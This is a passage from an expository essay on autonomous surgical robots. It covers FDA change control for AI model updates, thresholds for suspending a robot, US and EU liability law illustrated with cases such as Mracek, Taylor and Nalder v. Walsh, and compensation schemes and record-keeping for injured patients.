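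High confidence can be reasonable after changing a button's colour, but not after retraining the model that identifies the duct. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can increase the failure rate by any amount, and that only long use without a failure caused by the fix can show that it was safe.

Frequent updates also leave too few operations per version for sequential monitoring to work. If hospitals perform 400 operations a month and the manufacturer changes the model every three months, each version is used in about 1,200 operations, fewer than the average needed to detect a doubling in the rate of harm. Pooling data from all versions would produce a result sooner, but good versions could mask a bad one. Manufacturers should therefore release important updates less often and start each one at a few hospitals while others keep using the old version for comparison.

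The FDA handles some planned updates through a predetermined change control plan, which it can authorise along with the device. Congress gave it explicit power to do this in 2022, and the agency finalised guidance for AI-enabled software in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make and specifies how it will collect data, retrain the model, test each new version and release it. The plan also sets the criteria for passing the tests, assesses the risks of the changes and describes how the manufacturer will control them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

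For software that proposes a prostate boundary, a plan might allow retraining on more ultrasound images. The new version would have to match experts' boundaries at least as closely as the old one on a fixed set of test images, with results for very large prostates reported separately. A change that let the robot cut without the surgeon accepting the boundary should need a new submission, because it would alter who makes the decision.

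A test plan set in advance is much better than letting the manufacturer choose the tests after seeing the new model, but it can't establish that an update is free of rare harms. If a model makes a dangerous error in one patient in 1,000, a test set of 500 patients has about a 61% chance of containing no such error. The plan should therefore continue after release, monitoring each version separately and providing a way to restore the previous one.

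*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends that a reliability claim state which version and conditions of use it covers and which changes require a new assessment. This recommendation also suits surgical robots, because a new camera, a different type of patient or a change in how surgeons prepare the tissue could invalidate old results even if the robot's code stayed the same.

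### When to suspend a robot

Gumbs and colleagues call for monitoring with automatic suspension thresholds but don't specify them. The thresholds should depend on the kind of evidence as well as the number of injuries.

| What happens | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The robot keeps moving after a stop command, or cuts outside its approved limits | Suspend that version everywhere after one confirmed case, even if nobody is hurt |
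| The robot clips or cuts the wrong structure | Pause that task and examine the logs before the next patient |
| The sensitive sequential test raises an alarm | Check the patients, surgeons and software versions within days; pause if no harmless explanation emerges |
| The strict sequential test raises an alarm | Suspend until the manufacturer finds and corrects the cause |
| Overrides or near misses rise sharply after an update | Restore the previous version while investigating |
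| Logs or follow-up data stop arriving | Stop enrolling patients until monitoring resumes |

A single event can justify suspending a robot if it reveals a fault that will recur. If a robot fails to stop when someone presses its stop button, there is no need to wait for 1,600 operations to find out whether the rate has doubled. A single bile duct injury with no sign of a machine error does not by itself justify suspension, because surgeons cause such injuries too.

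Suspension can also harm patients. If a robot halves the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.15%, withdrawing it needlessly for 10,000 operations would cause about 15 extra injuries. Leaving it in use after its rate has doubled from 0.3% to 0.6% would cause about 30 extra injuries over the same number of operations. Hospitals and regulators should weigh these risks and agree on the thresholds for suspension before release, since a manufacturer facing an alarm has a strong incentive to argue that the latest injuries were exceptional.

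The agreement should also specify who can suspend use of the robot and what conditions would end the suspension. A hospital may have good reason to stop after a cluster of injuries too small to trigger a national alarm, and it shouldn't need the manufacturer's consent. Before the robot returns to use, the manufacturer should have to identify the fault and show that the correction works on the cases that went wrong. It should then have to restart at a few hospitals and count the corrected version's operations separately.

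## Deciding who answers for harm

Suspending a robot protects later patients but does not help anyone it has already injured. An injured patient may need another operation and months off work, and has to establish who should pay.

Suppose a robot mills a knee for an artificial joint. The surgeon's plan is sound, but the registration places it on the bone with a four-degree tilt. The surgeon confirms the registration, and the robot accurately mills the bone to the misplaced plan. The knee is unstable, and a year later the patient needs a second operation.

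The tilt could have several causes. The surgeon may have touched the wrong landmarks. Hospital staff may have used a bent pointer or left the leg loose in its clamp. The manufacturer's software may have accepted a poor match between the plan and the bone. In the United States the patient can sue all three, mostly under state law, but has to prove something different against each.

| Claim | What the patient must prove | Where proof can fail |
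|---|---|---|
| Surgeon: negligence | A competent surgeon would have acted differently, and this would have prevented the injury | The screen showed a good match, and nobody could see the tilt during milling |
| Hospital: negligence | Poor training, vetting of surgeons or maintenance led to the misplaced plan | Nobody recorded the state of the pointer or clamp that day |
| Manufacturer: defective product | The robot departed from its specification or had an unreasonably dangerous design, and this caused the injury | The robot milled accurately, and the manufacturer holds the logs |
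| Manufacturer: missing warning | An adequate warning would have changed what the surgeon or hospital did | The surgeon might have gone ahead anyway |

The claim against the surgeon depends on what the surgeon did in the few minutes before milling. The patient has a fairly strong case if the surgeon skipped the usual check with a tracked pointer, but if the surgeon did the check and the screen showed a good match, other surgeons may testify that they would have gone ahead too. Their testimony matters because courts generally expect an expert to define the standard of care, as Judge Kearney explained in *Delacruz Rivera v. Turner, M.D.* (2022), a Pennsylvania case about obstetricians.

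A hospital usually answers for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent itself, for example by letting an untrained surgeon use the robot. The patient still has to show that the hospital's negligence led to the tilt. A missed tracker service is weak evidence of this if the tracker was working properly on the day of the operation.

Accurate milling weakens a patient's case against the manufacturer because it suggests that the robot met its specification. The patient's better claim is that the design was unsafe because the robot relied on a single registration with no independent check. In many states, the patient must also identify a feasible safer design, such as one that takes a new image before cutting.

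Each defendant can blame another. The surgeon can cite the match on the screen, and the manufacturer can respond that the surgeon confirmed it. A patient who can't show which fault caused the tilt may receive no compensation, even if one of the three was certainly to blame.

### The need for an expert

Roland Mracek lost his lawsuit against Intuitive Surgical, the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot, even though the surgical team saw the robot fail. In 2005 a surgeon in Pennsylvania began removing Mracek's prostate with a da Vinci, which then displayed repeated error messages. The team restarted it several times, and a company representative came to help. The surgeon finished with ordinary keyhole instruments, which took about 45 minutes to set up. Mracek was left with erectile dysfunction and pain.

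In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), Mracek offered no expert report on the robot, arguing that the error messages made the defect obvious. Judge Kelly disagreed, ruling that jurors would need an expert to decide whether such a complex machine was defective. The surgeon's notes described the failure but not its cause, and no evidence showed that Mracek would have avoided his injuries if the robot had worked.

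In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010), the appeals court upheld the result mainly because Mracek lacked evidence of causation. Judge Barry wrote that his claim failed for this reason whether or not he needed expert reports. A patient therefore needs a medical account of how the machine's failure led to the injury as well as an engineering account of the failure.

Pennsylvania law lets a patient prove a defect indirectly, by showing that a product malfunctioned and ruling out misuse and other reasonable causes. This would hardly help the knee patient. The robot appeared to work normally, and only the logs could rule out the reasonable alternative that the surgeon touched the wrong landmark.

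In August 2025 the same appeals court explained when jurors can decide causation without an expert. *Slatowski v. Sig Sauer, Inc.* (Bibas, 2025) concerned an immigration officer whose pistol fired into his leg as he drew it. The court held that once experts had explained the pistol's design, jurors could decide from the officer's own testimony whether the design caused the shot. But it said an expert on causation is needed when complex machinery fails and the injured person doesn't know why. The knee patient, who was unconscious during the operation, is in that position.

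The court also agreed that the officer's experts could not testify about what caused this particular shot, because they had not tested pistols in similar conditions. An expert for the knee patient should therefore try to reproduce the tilt on a plastic bone, using the same software version, and see whether the robot accepts it.

Other recent courts have been just as strict about requiring experts. JD Supra's *Product Liability 2025 Year in Review* reports that in *Sundaramurthy v. Abbott Vascular*, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled for the manufacturer of a complex medical device because the plaintiff had named no expert to support the claimed defect. The requirement prevents juries from guessing, but it's hard on patients with modest injuries, because analysing a robot can cost more than they could recover.

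### Warning the hospital

Fred Taylor's case was about warnings. In 2008 a surgeon in Washington State removed Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. The surgeon had done 80 to 100 such operations by open surgery but only two with the robot, both supervised by another surgeon. Taylor's operation was his first unsupervised one with the robot.

Intuitive Surgical had advised surgeons to start with simple cases. It recommended choosing patients with a body mass index under 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and tilting them steeply head-down. Taylor's index was 39, he had had three such surgeries, and because of his weight the surgeon did not tilt him steeply. The operation tore his rectum and left him incontinent and unable to walk unaided. He died about four years later.

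In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (Owens, 2017), the surgeon, his practice and the hospital settled. A jury then found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. The Washington Supreme Court set that verdict aside and ordered a new trial, because the trial judge should have told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital.

Manufacturers can usually satisfy their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who is supposed to pass on what matters. The court held that this rule doesn't extend to the hospital, which buys the robot and decides which surgeons may use it. This hospital required surgeons to complete two supervised operations, while others in the state required three or four. A hospital that doesn't know a robot's risks can't set a sensible requirement. The court also held that the jury should judge the warnings under strict liability, which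 doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer was careless.

The decision binds only courts applying Washington law, and it didn't find Intuitive liable. The jury at the new trial could still consider whether the surgeon's own negligence broke the causal link between a missing warning and the injury. The reasoning also suits autonomous robots well. If the manufacturer of a bone mill knows that registration fails more often in severely deformed knees, it needs to tell the hospital, which can restrict those cases or require an extra check. The knee patient would have to show that the manufacturer didn't give this warning and that the hospital would have acted on it.

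### A robot and the wrong vertebra

The reported case closest to the knee example is *Nalder v. Walsh*, which a federal court in Mississippi decided in July 2026. Hudson (2026), a lawyer who writes for a blog about defending drug and device manufacturers, describes the claims. A surgeon used a robot to place screws in a patient's lower spine, and one went into the wrong place. According to the patient, the surgeon said the robot had "reprogrammed" itself onto the wrong vertebra. The surgeon moved the screw during the same operation, but the patient reported nerve problems in his right foot and sued the surgeon and the manufacturer.

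The manufacturer asked the court to dismiss the claims against it. Mississippi law requires a patient to say how a product departed from its specification or what safer design was feasible, and this patient had done neither. The judge still allowed the defect claims to continue. He relied on the surgeon's statement and on a letter sent six months before the operation, in which the FDA said that the manufacturer had failed to report five events suggesting misplaced screws.

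The warning claim failed because the patient didn't say what warning was missing or allege that it would have changed the surgeon's decision. The court also dismissed the breach of warranty claims.

Hudson thinks that the judge was too lenient and that the patient may struggle at the next stage, when he will need evidence. Hudson is probably right about the evidence, but the lenience makes sense because a patient can hardly explain how a robot failed before seeing its logs. But the surgeon's statement is weak evidence, because a surgeon facing a malpractice claim has good reason to blame the machine. Someone on the team might have selected the wrong vertebra. A record of each selection, with the time and the person who made it, could settle the question.

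The two Texas suits over the TruDi navigation system show how complicated the surgeon's position can be. Tuoi Tre News reports that a lawyer for one patient told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If so, he may have caused the injury because the display misled him. But he had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from the company that sold the system. According to one suit, he warned the company of unresolved problems before it added AI, though Reuters could not confirm that he did.

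Both cases were still open in February 2026, and a protective order kept key records from the public. That month, a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the parties in what appears to be one of these cases to settle a dispute over disclosing evidence, according to Law360's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026).

### Proof from many patients

When nobody can tell what went wrong in one operation, injury rates sometimes help. Suppose injuries occur at a rate *r*₀ without the robot and a higher rate *r*₁ with it, in otherwise similar patients. The share of injuries in the robot group that would not have happened without it is roughly

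(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁

US civil courts ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. If the only evidence is statistical, the robot must have more than doubled the risk, so that more than half of the injuries in robotic operations are attributable to it. Surgeon-controlled robots would meet this standard on the published rates of bile duct injury, which are 0.72% with a robot and 0.23% without. At those rates, about 68% of the bile duct injuries in robotic operations would be attributable to the robot.

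If a robot raised the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.5%, it would cause 20 of every 50 injuries. None of the 50 patients could use the rates to prove that the robot caused their injury, because the chance that it did would be only 40% for each of them. The manufacturer might therefore pay nothing, even though its robot had certainly caused some of the injuries. Courts also differ on how far they accept such figures without evidence about the individual patient.

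### How FDA approval can protect the manufacturer

A patient's ability to sue the manufacturer also depends on how the robot reached the US market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a woman continue her claims against the manufacturer of her pacemaker, which had failed and left her needing emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through the 510(k) process, which doesn't generally impose federal safety requirements on a device's design.

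The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), where a balloon catheter had burst during a procedure to open a patient's artery. The catheter had premarket approval (PMA), and the Court held that such approval imposes federal requirements. Federal law therefore bars state-law claims that would impose different or additional requirements, a rule called pre-emption. A patient can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements and state law imposes the same duty.

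The knee patient could therefore sue the manufacturer of a bone mill like TSolution One, which has 510(k) clearance, over its design. A patient whose eye was injured by an excimer laser would have a much harder case, because those lasers have PMA. The outcome is less clear for AquaBeam, which went through De Novo. Its special controls apply specifically to waterjets, so the manufacturer could argue that they override a conflicting state requirement, but the controls set no minimum accuracy that a patient's claim could conflict with.

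Federal law can pre-empt some claims over a device even when it was cleared through a 510(k). Law360's *Arizona Federal Judge Finds Certain Claims For Defective Screws Are Preempted* (2026) reports a January 2026 ruling in a suit over a spinal screw that had broken inside a patient. The judge found that federal law barred the negligence claims but not the design claims. Becker's Spine Review, in *Pedicle screw defect case moves forward with negligence claims dismissed*, specifies that the barred claims were for negligence per se, which treats breaking a rule as negligence in itself. Patients can't use such claims to enforce the FDA's rules on the agency's behalf.

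Courts have ruled both ways on pre-emption arguments. In May 2026, a Maryland judge rejected them in a case about a spinal cord stimulator (Mealey's, *Defective Spinal Cord Device Case Survives Motion To Dismiss*, 2026). In September, a Texas judge accepted them in a case about a heart device but gave the family 28 days to rewrite their claims (Mealey's, *Judge Dismisses Case Alleging Defective Heart Device Caused Death, Allows Amendment*, 2026).

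Pre-emption doesn't protect the surgeon or the hospital from ordinary malpractice claims. If the FDA required premarket approval (PMA) for highly autonomous robots, manufacturers would have to supply better evidence before sale, but injured patients would be left mainly with claims against the surgeon and hospital, who had the least control over what the robot did. Congress could avoid this by preserving claims against manufacturers of autonomous devices, or by pairing PMA with a compensation fund.

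### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises later from its own software update or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

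The directive also addresses how hard it is for patients to prove what happened inside a machine. A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose it, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. If the patient establishes a defect and the injury is typical of it, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury.

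The provision most useful to the knee patient applies when a case remains excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, for instance because it is technically complex. The patient then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court presumes it. Evidence from the logs that the software accepted an unusually poor match might be enough. The manufacturer could still rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the surgeon had touched the wrong landmarks and ignored a warning.

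The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A patient injured in 2028 by a robot that a hospital bought in 2024 would therefore generally have to rely on the old rules, unless a later update had substantially changed the robot. EU countries had to write the directive into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

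European courts had already made defects easier to prove in some cases. Chambers' *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from a group with a much higher failure rate than normal. The EU's Court of Justice held that each device in the group could count as defective without proof that it was itself faulty. By the same reasoning, a bone-milling robot might count as defective if its software version often misplaced plans. Monitoring each version separately would then help injured patients as well as hospitals.

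The directive doesn't cover negligence by surgeons or hospitals. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims remain under national law, so a European patient may find it easier to prove a case against the manufacturer than against a surgeon who carelessly confirmed a bad registration.

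The United States has no equivalent, although a bill called the AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products. Hudson sees the bill as part of the same trend and notes that it would let states set stricter rules.

### Blaming the supervisor

People tend to blame whoever was nearest the controls, whatever the law says about defects. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system similarly absorbs the blame, even for events they had little control over, and so protects the technology and its manufacturer.

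One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had signalled it to close, and the operators took this to mean it was shut. Another is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. Elish argues that blaming the operators, even when they made errors, draws attention away from the design that made those errors likely.

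A surgeon who confirms a tilted registration because the screen shows a good match is in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island. Blaming that surgeon would not make the next misplaced plan easier to see. It could also make supervision worse, because a surgeon who expects blame for every missed error has a reason to stop the robot needlessly, which can also injure patients.

There is still a good case for keeping surgeons answerable, since they choose the patient, approve the plan and decide whether to use the robot. If they faced no consequences, they would have less reason to repeat a check they doubted or refuse a robot they didn't trust. Patients also benefit from having someone who must explain what happened. Kernbach and colleagues note that identifiable people are accountable for today's surgical robots, and warn that more autonomy would create gaps in liability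 that current rules can't fill.

These arguments support holding surgeons responsible for what they could have checked, rather than for everything the robot did. Khanna and colleagues describe the surgeon's role as changing from performer to supervisor, and the standard of care should change with it. A court could reasonably ask whether a trained surgeon, seeing the same screen for the same length of time, would usually have noticed the error. Tests with planted faults could show how often surgeons do. Missing a four-degree tilt looks careless if nine surgeons in ten catch it, but if only one in ten does, the fault lies in the design of the check.

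### Manufacturers that accept liability

A manufacturer can also agree in advance to pay for harm. The company behind IDx-DR, the eye-screening software, has done so, which makes sense because no doctor reviews the results. In its 2019 policy on AI, the American Medical Association likewise called on developers of autonomous clinical systems to accept liability for system failures and wrong diagnoses, and to insure themselves.

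Accepting liability gives the manufacturer a strong reason to prevent errors, and the manufacturer is usually the only party that can redesign the robot. It also spares hospitals from taking on risks they can't assess. But the robot and the surgeon share the work, so the manufacturer would have to specify which injuries it would answer for. It might cover any injury from a misplaced plan if the surgeon had completed the required checks and the software had reported a good match. The surgeon would remain responsible for choosing the implant and for skipping a check.

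A manufacturer could undermine such a promise by requiring so many checks that surgeons would nearly always miss one. Hospitals should therefore agree to a short list that surgeons can complete in ordinary practice. Small companies may also be unable to compensate hundreds of people injured by a fault, so the promise is worth little without insurance.

### Shared insurance and no-fault compensation

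If the surgeon, hospital and manufacturer all contributed to one insurance policy, it could compensate the patient before anyone had worked out who was at fault, and the insurers could divide the cost later. A no-fault scheme goes further, because nobody has to establish negligence at all.

Sweden's patient insurance covers injuries from faulty medical equipment and from staff using equipment wrongly. The knee patient would not need to prove which of these caused the tilt, whereas a lawsuit could fail without that proof. New Zealand has compensated accidental injuries without proof of fault since 1974, but in exchange people largely lose the right to sue for damages.

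Under New Zealand's no-fault scheme, a patient must still show that treatment caused the injury and that the injury was not an ordinary consequence of the treatment. A stiff knee after a robotic operation, for example, might be a common result of knee replacement.

A scheme for surgical robots could charge a fee for each operation, much as the US vaccine injury programme collects 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. With invented figures, if 0.3% of operations led to a payment averaging $150,000 and administration took a tenth of the fund, the fee would be

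0.003 × $150,000 / 0.9 = $500

The main objection is that a manufacturer that pays a flat fee gains nothing by making its robot safer. Basing the fee on each robot's injury record would help, since the fee for a robot with twice the injury rate would be $1,000 per operation. But it takes thousands of operations to measure the rate of rare injuries reliably, so the fee would adjust slowly. A new robot would also have no record to base it on. A scheme should therefore be able to recover money from a manufacturer that hid a known fault or a surgeon who was reckless.

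For an injury like the knee patient's, it seems best for a fund, financed mainly by the manufacturer, to pay the patient promptly, and for surgeons and hospitals to stay answerable for the checks they control. The manufacturer's share should be larger for robots that make more of their own decisions.

### The records each scheme needs

| Who pays | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Surgeon | The plan, what the screen showed, which checks the surgeon made and when, and any alarms or overrides |
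| Hospital | Training and supervised operations, maintenance, the manufacturer's warnings and what staff did about them |
| Manufacturer | Software version, registration data, planned and actual tool paths, earlier complaints, and the conditions covered by its promise |
| Insurance or no-fault fund | The injury and its likely connection to treatment; for setting fees, all operations and injuries for each robot and version |

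The registration data matter most to the knee patient. The robot should save the positions of all the landmarks the surgeon touched as well as the final score for the match between plan and bone, because a bad registration can produce a good score. An expert can then compare those positions with a later scan to work out whether the surgeon, the pointer or the software introduced the tilt.

The hospital should also keep its own copy of the data from every operation, in a format that an independent engineer can read, for at least as long as a patient has to bring a claim. A patient may not learn of the tilt for months, and by then the robot may have overwritten its logs or an update may have replaced the software. The hospital should therefore keep the old software version available too, or require the manufacturer to, so that an expert can rerun the case.
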